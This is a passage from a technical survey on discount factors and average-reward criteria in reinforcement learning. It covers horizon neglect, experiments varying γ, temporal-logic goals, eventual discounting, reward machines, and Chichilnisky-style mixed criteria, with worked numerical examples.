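As Xu and colleagues explain, standard algorithms look for the best action in each state and ignore how the choice changes the share of time spent in each state, so they don't maximise the average discounted value. Naik and colleagues give an example with a single choice, between a reward of 1 at once and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes return to the choice after five steps, and the 2 comes on the fifth, the delayed option has the higher average reward (0.4 against 0.2). At γ = 0.5, it also has the higher average discounted value (0.8 against 0.4). But at the moment of choice, the discounted value is 1.03 for the immediate option and 0.13 for the delayed one, so the agent always takes the immediate reward. It switches only when γ is above about 0.84.

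The paper's title overstates its conclusion. Weighting states according to where the agent starts gives a well-defined objective, and Dewanto and Gallagher write the discounted objective this way. Naik and colleagues reject this option because it gives too much importance to the early part of an agent's life. That is a good reason to dislike the objective, but it doesn't show that no well-defined objective exists. In the example with two rooms, an agent that always starts in Y should choose b under this objective, although a earns twice as much in the long run. So the designer has to choose between an objective that neglects the long run and one in which the discount makes no difference.

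Their practical conclusion, that agents which run indefinitely should maximise average reward, still has supporters. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the argument and adds that many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

### What trained agents do

Many researchers treat γ as a setting of the training algorithm and judge the trained agent by its undiscounted reward. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the discounted objective a "crutch" for optimising long-term average performance. Judging agents this way gives some protection against a badly chosen γ, because a designer who sees a poor score can try another value. But the test only reveals losses that occur while it runs, so a test of 1,000 steps would miss a loss that starts after that.

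In theory, agents trained with a low γ neglect delayed rewards, and simple agents also do so in practice. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small grid with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state. With γ below about 0.83, the agents settled on policies that earned a lower average reward than the best policy. With γ far above 0.83, they learned more slowly.

Samiei and colleagues also used grid worlds, with ten values of γ from 0.5 to 1, and scored each agent by its undiscounted reward. The best γ depended on the task. When agents had to collect 40 scattered items, effective horizons of about 11 and 22 steps worked best, and the longer one did better when the items were more spread out. A task with a large prize that disappeared after a time limit required an effective horizon of about 88 steps. Agents with still longer horizons did substantially worse on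 that task, although their objective was closer to the undiscounted score.

The same trade-off appears in larger systems. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks with no time limit. They ran each combination of task and algorithm ten times with γ = 0.99 and ten times with γ = 0.999, for three million steps per run, and compared the average rewards over the last 10,000 steps. Although the higher γ should have brought the objective closer to this measure, the score fell in 53 of the 60 combinations, in some cases by less than 1%. On one version of a task where a humanoid robot has to run, the margin over a random policy shrank by 42% to 75%.

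The main exception was Swimmer, in which a snake-like robot has to move forward. Raising γ to 0.999 increased the margin over a random policy about eightfold for two of the algorithms, TD3 and SAC. Adamczyk and colleagues also found that SAC does poorly on Swimmer at the usual γ of 0.99 but can solve it with a carefully tuned γ. Their average-reward version of SAC did well without a discount factor.

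Swimmer shows horizon neglect most clearly in these experiments, but the discount explains only part of the result. A third algorithm, DDPG, performed 89% worse on Swimmer when γ rose. Wan and colleagues also found that the robot's joint angles could grow without limit, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen. Expressing the angles within a single turn left the task unchanged but improved TD3's performance by 347% and SAC's by 1,027%.

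The losses at high γ are mostly failures of learning. An agent with an average reward of 5 per step has discounted values of around 500 at γ = 0.99 and around 5,000 at γ = 0.999. Its choices depend on differences between actions that may be only a few units, and a network that also has to learn the large value shared by all actions can easily get those differences wrong. Wan and colleagues tested a remedy called reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward. It raised performance by 9% to 158% on average, depending on the algorithm, although nearly all of the 158% came from one task, Swimmer. Performance still fell as γ rose, but much less sharply.

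Switching to average reward does not guarantee success either. Adamczyk and colleagues compared their algorithm with three earlier average-reward algorithms and found that the earlier ones failed to make meaningful progress on some of the harder walking tasks.

In one experiment, ignoring the future made agents more cautious. Wan and colleagues compared agents that counted only the rewards before a fall with agents that also counted later rewards, minus a penalty of 10 per fall. With SAC on the humanoid task, the agents that ignored later rewards fell about once in 10,000 steps, while those that counted them fell about 160 times. The agents that fell more often still earned more reward per step, 8.0 against 6.2, because they could move more aggressively and start again after falling. Which behaviour is better depends on whether a penalty of 10 reflects the real harm of a fall.

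Other experiments show how γ affects when an agent decides to finish. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trained agents to write formulas that predict share prices, one symbol at a time. If the reward comes only at the end, each extra symbol multiplies it by γ. At γ = 0.9, a formula of 20 symbols has to earn almost five times the reward of one with five symbols for the agent to prefer it. The agents did best at γ = 1, as this predicts. *Learning to Explore* (2026) varied γ from 0.5 to 1 for agents based on language models. Agents with a lower γ took fewer steps before giving a final answer, while those with γ near 1 explored too much.

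The effect can be modest when tasks are short. *Back to the Definition* (2026) also trained language-model agents, and raising γ from 0.8 to 0.99 improved their scores from 95.6 to 96.9 on household tasks and from 76.3 to 81.0 on online shopping. Sometimes the reward function matters more than the horizon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), agents adjusted a search algorithm's settings as it ran. With one version of the reward, γ values of 0.9998 and 1 gave the most robust results on three of four problem sizes, but with another, a higher γ tended to make results worse.

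Agents in *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searched for promising solar-cell materials. Their reward was the predicted efficiency of the new candidate minus that of the previous one. Agents with γ = 0 learned well, while those with γ = 0.99 barely improved on random choices. A good candidate raises the reward now and lowers it by the same amount at the next step, so at γ = 0.99 the two effects almost cancel, leaving a hundredth of the signal. Apart from effects at the end of a run, this smaller signal doesn't change which policy is best. The γ = 0.99 agents therefore did poorly because they failed to learn that policy, not because their objective favored a worse one.

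Trained agents therefore show horizon neglect when γ is low and the delayed reward is large enough to notice, but raising γ often harms learning before it extends their foresight. None of these experiments tests the extreme trade that opened this section. An agent that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99 has a discounted value of about 100, and permanently losing that reward from step 1,000 lowers the value by 0.0043, or one part in 23,000. The errors in a neural network's estimates are probably much larger than that. An optimal agent would accept the loss for a gain of 0.01, while a trained agent might accept or refuse it by accident. A gain of 1 is much easier to learn about, so training would favour accepting the loss.

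## Long-run goals in temporal logic under discounted and average reward

The owner of a fishery may want the fish never to die out. A reward for each tonne caught cannot express that goal, because it concerns the whole future rather than any one harvest. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for specifying how hardware and software must behave over time, can state it directly. An LTL formula is either true or false of an infinite run, and the agent has to maximise the probability that it is true. Rewards are chosen afterwards, only to train the agent, so we can compare the goal with the behaviour that maximises discounted or average reward.

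### Always, eventually and infinitely often

Suppose a robot looks after a building. Three of the simplest goals it could have are:

- Always avoid the stairwell. One visit, at any step, makes this false for good.
- Eventually reach the charger. One visit, at any step, makes this true for good.
- Inspect the pump infinitely often. In LTL this reads "always eventually": at every step, another inspection still lies ahead. It is a recurrence objective.

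Only the recurrence objective is prefix-independent, and no finite stretch of behaviour can settle whether it is satisfied. Designers can also combine goals. For example, the agent in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) must alternate forever between a yellow zone and a red one while always avoiding a blue one.

To train an agent on such a goal, researchers usually turn the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that follows the run step by step and tracks progress. Some of its states are accepting, and a run satisfies the goal exactly when it can bring the automaton to an accepting state infinitely often. Adding the automaton's state to the agent's state therefore turns every LTL goal into a recurrence objective.

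### A deadline for "eventually"

The word "eventually" sets no deadline. A robot that must eventually reach the charger satisfies the goal whether it takes five steps or five billion. The agent that idles for a trillion steps on average is still certain to start work eventually. The goal in the procrastination paradox, "somebody presses the button", has the same form. Because the goal itself allows the delay, a criterion that represents the goal perfectly also allows it.

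LTL cannot bound the wait, as *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) points out. Prompt-LTL extends LTL with a "prompt-eventually" operator. As *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines it, the event must happen within k steps, with the same k throughout the run. This adds little for a single trip to the charger, since any robot that arrives does so within some number of steps. But if the robot must always inspect the pump promptly, one k has to cover every wait. A robot that inspects the pump at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fails this requirement because its waits grow without bound, though it satisfies the ordinary recurrence objective.

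Window objectives apply the same idea to average reward. *Looking at Mean-Payoff and Total-Payoff through Windows* (2013) introduced a version in which the average reward may fall below a required level, but the agent has to make up the shortfall within a set number of steps. If the required level is 0.5 and the window is 100 steps, an agent that earns 0 per step while idle and 1 while working can idle for at most 50 steps in a row.

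This works only if the requirement applies from the first step. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes this direct version from a prefix-independent one, which applies only from some point on and so lets the agent idle for a million steps first. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) shows that, with a fixed window, the version that allows this delay takes polynomial time to compute, while the direct version is PSPACE-hard, which probably rules out a fast general algorithm.

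A firm bound can also be too strict for a random environment. Brihaye and colleagues motivate windows with a server that should not keep requests waiting arbitrarily long. But they also describe a random process that satisfies its long-run goal on every run, although each "request" has probability 1/2^(λ−1) of going λ steps without an answer. Requests keep coming, so for any fixed λ, waits longer than λ recur forever and the window objective has probability 0. This is true even with λ = 21, when only about one request in a million waits too long. A designer could instead cap the long-run share of late answers, but that share is an average, so any finite number of late answers leaves it unchanged.

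### A gamble for more frequent reward

Even if the designer accepts the recurrence objective as it stands, training for it with a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state and the usual discounting can go wrong. Voloshin and colleagues show this with a single choice between two actions. Action A leads to a loop that passes through an accepting state every second step, so it is certain to satisfy the goal. Action B leads with probability α to a loop that is in an accepting state at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The choice is like one between a long, safe corridor to the pump and a short cut where the robot might get stuck for good.

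Counted from the first possible visit, A is worth 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − γ²), and B is worth α/(1 − γ). Since 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), the agent prefers B exactly when

α > 1/(1 + γ)

Voloshin and colleagues state that the agent chooses B for any γ when α > 1/2. This is a little too strong, because the agent still chooses A when α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5.

| Criterion | B wins when α is above | Value of A | Value of B at α = 0.6 |
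|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 0.526 | 5.26 | 6.00 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.503 | 50.3 | 60.0 |
| Limit average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Voloshin and colleagues call this "catastrophic myopic behavior", but a short horizon does not cause it. The gamble becomes more attractive as γ rises, and it is most attractive under limit-average reward, which has no effective horizon. Part of the problem is that the goal requires only that inspections never cease, yet B's loop yields twice as much reward as A's because inspections occur twice as often. If both loops gave a reward of 1 at every step, A would be worth 1/(1 − γ) and B α/(1 − γ), and A would be better under either criterion for every α below 1.

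Discounting also has a fault of its own, which appears when frequency plays no part. Suppose a robot can either take a route that reaches the charger for certain in 100 steps, or take a gamble that reaches it at once with probability 0.4 and otherwise never. It earns 1 per step forever after it arrives. Limit-average reward ranks the two options correctly, giving the certain route 1 and the gamble 0.4. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the certain route is worth 36.6 and the gamble 40, so the robot gambles. The same happens if the robot earns a single reward for arriving. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) explains that arriving at step k is then worth γ^k, so for any fixed γ a poor gamble can beat a certain route that is long enough.

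### Discounting visits instead of steps

Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which keeps the reward of 1 per visit but changes the criterion. It multiplies the weight on future rewards by γ after each visit to an accepting state and leaves the weight unchanged at other steps. Every run with infinitely many visits is then worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), however far apart the visits are. A is worth 1/(1 − γ) and B only α/(1 − γ), so the agent takes A. More reward is never worse under this criterion, and the criterion is a reasonable interpretation of the goal. The gamble therefore counts as criterion-induced under the earlier test, although a designer could equally well change the reward instead.

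The match with the goal is not exact, because a run that fails may collect some reward first. Let m be the highest expected number of visits that any policy makes on its failed runs. Voloshin and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under eventual discounting falls short of the best achievable probability of success by at most

2m·ln(1/γ)

If m is 10, the bound is 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.9999. In a finite environment, where the agent only needs to consider finitely many policies, m is finite and the shortfall goes to zero as γ approaches 1. With infinitely many policies, m can be infinite, because some policies may succeed for arbitrarily long before they fail, so no test of finite length can distinguish them from good ones.

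Even a finite m can be large, and it depends on probabilities that the agent does not know. Suppose a loop visits an accepting state on each pass and then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down permanently. It will eventually fail, after 1,000 visits on average. At γ = 0.99 its value is 1/(1 − 0.99·0.999), or about 91. A policy that succeeds forever with probability 0.9, and otherwise never visits an accepting state, has a value of only 90. The agent therefore chooses the loop, which is certain to fail, and switches only when γ is above about 0.991. Horizon neglect remains, but the effective horizon is now 69 visits instead of 69 steps.

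However, the repair does not penalize delay between visits. Jackermeier and Abate (2024) point out in *DeepLTL* that eventual discounting gives the same return to every policy that eventually reaches a target, however many steps it takes, so the agent that idles for a trillion steps is optimal again. They therefore go back to discounting every step, on the grounds that people often prefer a faster agent even if it is slightly less likely to succeed. Their agents beat earlier methods on both success and speed, but the criterion does not limit how much success probability an agent gives up for speed. In the choice between A and B at γ = 0.99, the agent would accept almost a 50% chance of permanent failure to visit twice as often.

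### Building the discount into the logic

A logic can also grade how well a run satisfies a goal. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014) do this in *Discounting in LTL*, where a formula's value lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the wait grows. They prefer this to a prompt operator, which bounds the wait, because a bound classes every time as either soon enough or too late, whereas nearness is a matter of degree.

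*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of discounted LTL for Markov decision processes, with a discount factor λ per step. If the robot first reaches the charger at step n, "eventually reach the charger" has the value λⁿ. "Always avoid the stairwell" has the value 1 − λⁿ if the robot first enters the stairwell at step n, and 1 if it never does.

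A later failure thus scores higher than an earlier one. This is sensible when failure is unavoidable, since ordinary LTL gives the robot no reason to delay it. But when the robot could avoid failing altogether, the safety rule exhibits horizon neglect, because a late failure barely lowers the score. At λ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to enter the stairwell at step 1,000 scores 0.99996. It ranks above a robot that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering at once and otherwise never enters, which scores 0.9999.

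Discounting also lets a run partly satisfy a specification that contradicts itself. If a lamp must always stay on and must also eventually go off, no run satisfies the ordinary formula. In the discounted logic, the value of a conjunction is the lower of the values of its two parts. If the lamp goes off at step n, the requirement to stay on has value 1 − λⁿ and the requirement to go off has value λⁿ. The lower of these is highest when λⁿ is closest to 1/2, which for λ = 0.99 is at n = 69. The optimal policy therefore keeps the lamp on until step 69, and the agent needs enough memory to count that far. Alur and colleagues show that if the operators in a formula have different discount factors, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

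Alur and colleagues prove that an algorithm for discounted LTL can guarantee a near-optimal policy, with high confidence, after a number of mistakes bounded in advance. No algorithm can guarantee this for ordinary LTL. Suppose that one of two actions keeps the robot safe forever and the other carries a risk δ of a fatal fall at each step. The smaller δ is, the longer it takes to tell the actions apart, and δ is unknown, so the number of mistakes cannot be bounded in advance. Discounted LTL gives late failures little weight, so both actions score nearly 1 when δ is small enough, and the algorithm does not need to tell them apart.

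### Translating goals into rewards

A more ambitious approach is to find rewards that reproduce an LTL goal exactly. An optimality-preserving translation constructs rewards from the goal and the environment's states and actions, without knowledge of the transition probabilities. Every policy that maximises the criterion under these rewards must also maximise the probability of satisfying the goal. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 proof that no such translation into discounted reward exists, even for "eventually reach" goals.

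For limit-average reward, the answer depends on whether the reward function has memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step at home, the car can stay or drive to the station, and from there it can drive back. A successful car waits at home for some number of steps, makes the trip, and then stays at home forever. If the reward depends only on the current step, this car's limit average is the reward for staying at home. A car that never leaves has the same limit average, because the trip takes only finitely many steps. So the car that never leaves is optimal whenever the successful one is.

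A reward machine solves this problem by giving the reward function a finite memory. In this example, it records whether the car has made no visits, one, or more than one, and it can give a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The paper proves that every LTL goal has an optimality-preserving translation into limit-average reward that uses a reward machine.

The construction avoids the problem with frequency. It is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, though the general proof does not assume this. The designer looks for sets of states in which the agent can stay forever, move from any state to any other, and satisfy the goal. Within such a set, the machine selects a routine, with one prescribed action in each state, that keeps returning to an accepting state. Without the routine, the agent could earn a reward of 1 for every step in the set and never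 visit an accepting state. The agent gets a long-run average reward of 1 only if it eventually commits to such a routine. In the choice between A and B, both loops are such routines, so A has an average of 1 and B an average of α.

The goal allows delay, and a faithful translation does too, so the car may stay at home for a thousand years before its one trip. The translation also doesn't make learning faster. The paper's algorithm finds optimal policies only in the limit, by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the algorithm had not been implemented and that it gives no insight into when the optimal policy will be found.

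Their own method works on reachability directly, in stages. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 1/2^k and looks for a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with error probability at most 1/2^k. Deterministic policies that depend only on the current state have a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the assumption holds and 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 1/2^k of the best must be optimal. The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage onwards every policy the method finds is optimal. The learner cannot tell when it has reached that stage, because the stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

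### Learning in a single run

Many algorithms for LTL goals train in episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each one, but a robot that looks after a real building gets no such resets. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* offers an algorithm that learns without them. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that a run that satisfies the goal still satisfies it when any finite prefix is added to the start. "Eventually reach" and "infinitely often" meet the second condition, but "always avoid" does not, because one mistake violates it and an agent in a single run is likely to make mistakes while it learns. The paper notes that a designer can replace any goal with the requirement that it hold from some point on. This greatly weakens a safety rule, because "eventually, always avoid the stairwell" permits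 any finite number of visits.

The automaton can introduce irreversible choices that the environment does not have. If the goal is for a light to end up either always on or always off, the automaton has to commit to one of these and cannot switch, even though the light can. The algorithm therefore allows the agent to return the automaton, but not the world, to its starting state for a penalty, while each accepting step earns 1. With a large enough penalty, the optimal policies that depend only on the current state reset finitely often and satisfy the goal. The penalty required depends on the unknown environment. An agent with unlimited memory could still violate the goal without lowering its average reward. If the light should end up always on, the agent can leave it on for one step, switch it off and reset, leave it on for two steps, and so on. The light never stays on permanently, but the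 resets become so rare that they do not affect the average.

Rewarding frequency does no harm in this setting. The agent can get out of any state, so no gamble can lead to a dead end, and the best achievable probability of success is always either 0 or 1. The agent therefore never faces a choice like the one between A and B.

The paper compares the algorithm with two earlier methods that use discounting. For each method and example, the researchers drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps without resets. In every example, the new algorithm found a policy that was certain to succeed under at least some settings, while in many examples the earlier methods never did. The earlier methods rely on resets, so this comparison put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers allowed them resets and tuned all three methods by hand, the differences were smaller. The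 new algorithm was the fastest in three of ten examples and tied for fastest in a fourth. In one example it took 1.0 seconds, compared with 20.2 and 9.9 for the earlier methods, but in another it took 16.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 and 3.1. The environments had only between 4 and 2,592 states, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work with neural networks.

### Ever rarer visits

A designer may want an agent to meet a long-run goal and also earn a high average reward. For example, a factory agent might earn 1 for each step of production and 0 for each step of maintenance, but be required to do maintenance infinitely often. Combining the two requirements gives a mean-payoff parity objective. Parity is a general way of encoding LTL goals, in which each state has a number and a run succeeds if the smallest number it visits infinitely often is even. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity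 Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) defines the value of a run as its limit-average reward if it succeeds and minus infinity if it fails.

An agent that does maintenance after every m steps of production has an average reward of m/(m + 1), which is 0.99 at m = 99 and 0.999 at m = 999. The average keeps rising as m grows, so no m is best. As with Hutter's lazy agent, these improving policies converge to one of the worst policies, which never does maintenance.

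Unlike the lazy agent's problem, this one has an optimal policy. In the construction by Bouyer and colleagues, the agent starts round i with the required maintenance and then produces for i steps. Its average tends to 1, and maintenance never stops but becomes ever rarer. The agent does maintenance about once in 1,400 steps after a million steps, and about once in 1.4 million after a trillion. No policy with finite memory can match it, because the gaps have to grow without limit. The criterion rewards this procrastination only slightly, since extending the gap from a thousand steps to a million raises the average by about 0.001.

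*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* uses a method that avoids the growing gaps in exchange for slightly less than the maximum average reward. At each step, a switch in the agent's state flips with a small probability β. The agent then receives less than any ordinary reward at each step until it performs the required act, which flips the switch back. If β is small enough and the penalties for resets are large enough, the optimal policy satisfies the goal and its average reward is within any chosen margin of the maximum. On seven test problems, the trained agents always satisfied the goal. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the maximum on six problems and within 0.1 on the seventh.

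The paper also shows how to make such a policy exactly optimal by letting β shrink to zero over time. A designer should be wary of doing so. With β fixed at 0.05, production continues for about 20 steps on average before the next call to maintenance. If β shrinks, the calls become ever rarer, and the designer has already judged the resulting gain too small to matter.

The designer could also require only that the average reward meet some threshold. Dantam and Mayr show that the memory needed depends on whether the average must be strictly above the threshold or may equal it. Suppose that production gives no reward and each maintenance step gives a reward of -1. An agent that must keep its average at 0 or more has to space maintenance further and further apart, which takes infinite memory. Now suppose that each production step gives a reward of 0.01 and the average must be strictly above 0.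 The rewards from production can now offset maintenance at a steady rate, so the agent can switch to maintenance with probability 0.005 at each production step. This gives an average of about 0.005 and takes no memory.

Dantam and Mayr prove that, for the strict version, every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, if the agent may choose at random. Without randomness, the agent may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. If the agent faces an opponent, a randomised policy needs as many memory states as the parity condition has even numbers.

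With a strict threshold, the agent no longer needs ever longer gaps between maintenance, but it can still use them. With production at 0.01 per step, the agent that works in rounds also keeps its average above 0, so it is exactly as good as one that does maintenance every 200 steps. To exclude it, the designer has to limit the gap directly, for example by requiring that maintenance always happen within 500 steps.

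## Criteria that give weight to both the present and the far future

Discounting gives almost no weight to late rewards, and limit-average reward gives none to early ones. Adding the two criteria together gives weight to both early and late rewards. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proposed such a sum for ranking sustainable development plans, and researchers on Markov decision processes have studied a very similar one. However, an agent that maximizes such a sum can still end up postponing forever.

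### Dictatorships of the present and of the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, considers infinite streams of utility, with one number between 0 and 1 for each generation. Rewards per step can take the place of utilities per generation. A criterion has to rank every pair of streams, and it has to rank a stream higher if one generation gains and nobody loses. Two axioms then forbid what Chichilnisky calls dictatorships:

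- **No dictatorship of the present.** A criterion is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it ranks stream X above stream Y, there is some step N such that no change to either stream after step N can upset the ranking.
- **No dictatorship of the future.** A criterion is a dictatorship of the future if, whenever it ranks X above Y, no change to any finite prefix of either stream can upset the ranking.

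The step N may differ from one pair of streams to the next, so a dictatorship of the present can respond to late rewards, as it must when two streams differ only at step 1,000. But the infinitely many rewards after step N can't reverse the ranking set by the rewards up to that step.

Discounting is a dictatorship of the present, meaning that whenever it ranks one stream above another, there is a cutoff after which no change in rewards can reverse the ranking. At γ = 0.9, the factory that sells off its stock (1 for ten steps, then 0 forever) ranks above the one that refits (0 for ten steps, then 1 forever). No change after the first ten steps can reverse this, because the first factory already has the worst possible continuation and the second has the best. The same happens with other pairs. If discounted values are multiplied by 1 − γ, so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1, then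 changing everything after the first K steps of two streams shifts the difference between their values by at most 2γ^K. If the difference is 0.01, the first 51 steps settle the ranking at γ = 0.9, and the first 528 settle it at γ = 0.99. Raising γ therefore delays the cutoff without removing it. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) repeats the common complaint that discounting disregards future generations too much even when the discount factor is close to 1.

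Limit-average reward is a dictatorship of the future because changing any finite number of early rewards does not affect it (prefix independence). It also violates the requirement that a gain for one generation raise a stream's rank.

Chichilnisky rejects several other criteria. Ranking streams by their worst-off generation, in the spirit of John Rawls, ignores gains to everyone else. The overtaking criterion ranks X above Y if X's running total eventually stays ahead of Y's, so it cannot rank two streams whose totals keep overtaking each other.

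### A sum that satisfies both axioms

Chichilnisky proves that some criteria do satisfy both axioms. They have the form

λ(0)·r(0) + λ(1)·r(1) + λ(2)·r(2) + … + φ(r)

where the weights λ(t) are positive and have a finite sum, and φ(r) is a positive multiple of the limit of the rewards. Ordinary discounting is one choice of weights. The weighted sum responds to every early step, and φ responds only to the limit, so neither the present nor the future can dictate every ranking.

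A further theorem covers criteria that satisfy both axioms, vary continuously with the rewards, and trade off rewards at different steps at fixed rates, whatever the rewards' levels. Every such criterion must be a weighted sum of the rewards plus a term that is 0 for any stream with only finitely many nonzero rewards.

For streams without a limit, Chichilnisky extends φ with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that an extension exists but gives no formula for it. The long-run average is a natural substitute, since it equals the limit whenever the rewards converge, but it may not exist either. The lim inf of the average always gives a number, but using it gives up the fixed rates. For example, the average of Hutter's sequence of ever longer runs has a lim inf of 1/3, and so does that of the same sequence with its 0s and 1s exchanged. The two sequences add up to a stream of all 1s, whose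 average is 1, not 2/3. A discounted sum plus this lim inf still satisfies both axioms, but the further theorem doesn't cover it.

Chichilnisky illustrates the effect of the limit term with an economy that needs trees. Unless people limit cutting during the first N periods, the forest later dies out and utility is zero from then on. Suppose restraint gives a utility of 0.5 in every period, while overcutting gives 0.6 for ten periods, 0.5 for the next fifty and 0 forever after. At γ = 0.9, the normalised discounted value is 0.50 for restraint and 0.56 for overcutting, so a discounting planner destroys the forest. With half the weight on the limit, restraint scores 0.50 and overcutting 0.28.

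The limit term works well here because the forest can be saved only in the first ten periods, so a planner who wants it in the long run has to act early.

### The weighted criterion in decision processes

For a Markov decision process, the corresponding criterion is

w·(1 − γ)·(discounted value) + (1 − w)·(limit-average reward)

with a weight w between 0 and 1. As Feinberg and Shwartz report in *Mixed Criteria*, Golabi, Kulkarni and Way used a mixture of discounted and average reward as early as 1982, to manage a state's road surfaces. Krass, Filar and Sinha (1992), in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process*, studied the criterion in general. They found that an optimal policy might not exist, but that a policy with a very simple structure can come as close to the supremum as the designer likes.

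The structure is easiest to see in a recoverable environment, where the best average is the same from every state. Liu and Filar (1995), in *Weighted Markov Decision Processes with Perturbation*, restate the result for this case. The agent follows a policy that is optimal under discounting for a fixed number of steps, τ, and then switches permanently to one that is optimal under limit-average reward. The first phase doesn't lower the long-run average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the switch lowers the discounted part of the criterion by at most w·γ^τ. With w = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, an agent that switches after 38 steps scores within 0.01 of what it would score with both the best discounted value and the best average.

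In other environments, the first phase may do permanent damage, so the agent has to consider the second phase when planning the first. Liu and Filar's algorithm picks a step late enough that the discounted weight beyond it is negligible, and assumes the agent follows an average-optimal policy from there on. It then works backwards to the start, choosing the action with the best weighted score at each step.

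### Procrastination returns

Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step for as long as it stays with its present method. It may switch to a better one at any time, which pays 0 for ten steps and then 1 forever. Let γ be 0.9, with half the weight on each part of the criterion. If the agent switches after n steps, its normalised discounted value is 0.6 − 0.251·0.9ⁿ and its average is 1, so its score is

0.8 − 0.126·0.9ⁿ

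| When the agent switches | Discounted part | Average part | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.35 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After 10 steps | 0.51 | 1 | 0.76 |
| After 50 steps | 0.599 | 1 | 0.799 |
| Never | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Every further step of delay raises the score. No policy attains the supremum of 0.8, and the policies that approach it converge to never switching, which has the lowest score in the table. Changing the weight does not help, because for any w strictly between 0 and 1, each further step of delay raises the discounted part without lowering the average part.

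An agent that maximizes only discounted reward never switches, which is horizon neglect. If it maximizes only limit-average reward, it should switch, but the date doesn't matter. If it maximizes the sum of the two, it should switch, but switching later is always better.

Krass and colleagues proved that policies that switch once come close to the supremum. An agent that switches after 25 steps is within 0.01 of it, but so is an agent that switches after a million steps, which scores slightly higher. A designer who asks only for a nearly optimal policy therefore puts no limit on the delay.

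The agent also scores higher by choosing at random than by following any deterministic rule that ignores the date. Such a rule must either switch at once, which scores 0.67, or never switch, which scores 0.60. Switching with probability 0.01 at each step scores 0.788. This illustrates another result of Krass and colleagues, that randomised policies can outperform deterministic ones when both depend only on the current state.

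Raising γ removes the problem. Above about 0.950, switching at once is optimal under both discounting and the average criterion, so it is optimal under any mixture of them. Liu and Filar prove that every finite environment has such a threshold, beyond which a single policy is optimal for both parts. The designer then gains nothing from the average term, since discounting alone would lead to the same behaviour. The mixture makes a difference only when different policies are optimal for its two parts, and in that case the mixture may have no optimal policy.

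### Replacing the average with a second discount factor

Feinberg and Shwartz consider it more natural, and easier, to combine two discounted values, one of them with a discount factor close to 1. An optimal policy then exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. In the example, if a discounted value with γ = 0.999 replaces the average, the best policy switches after 40 steps and scores 0.786. Waiting longer lowers the γ = 0.999 part of the score by more than it raises the other part.

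The optimal policy has to depend on the time step. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994) shows that policies that ignore the time step may not even come close to the optimum. An agent that replans at every step and ignores the past finds each time that switching in 40 steps is best, so it never switches. The agent in the Procrastinator's Peril, which also had two discount factors, fails in the same way.

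Pitis's repair for that agent, carrying the weights forward from step to step, is also enough here, and the agent switches after 40 steps as planned. The repair isn't enough with the average term. The agent then ranks its options consistently over time, but one more step of delay still raises the score by a tiny amount, so it keeps waiting. This agent needs both the repair, which removes the time inconsistency, and the second discount factor, which ensures that an optimum exists.

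### Generations with conflicting plans

In *Generations playing a Chichilnisky game*, Asheim and Ekeland (2014) found the same two problems in a standard model of economic growth. In this model, a society has a stock, such as capital or a natural resource, that produces a yield. Each generation decides how much to consume and how much to add to the stock or take from it. The criterion combines discounted utility with the limit of utility.

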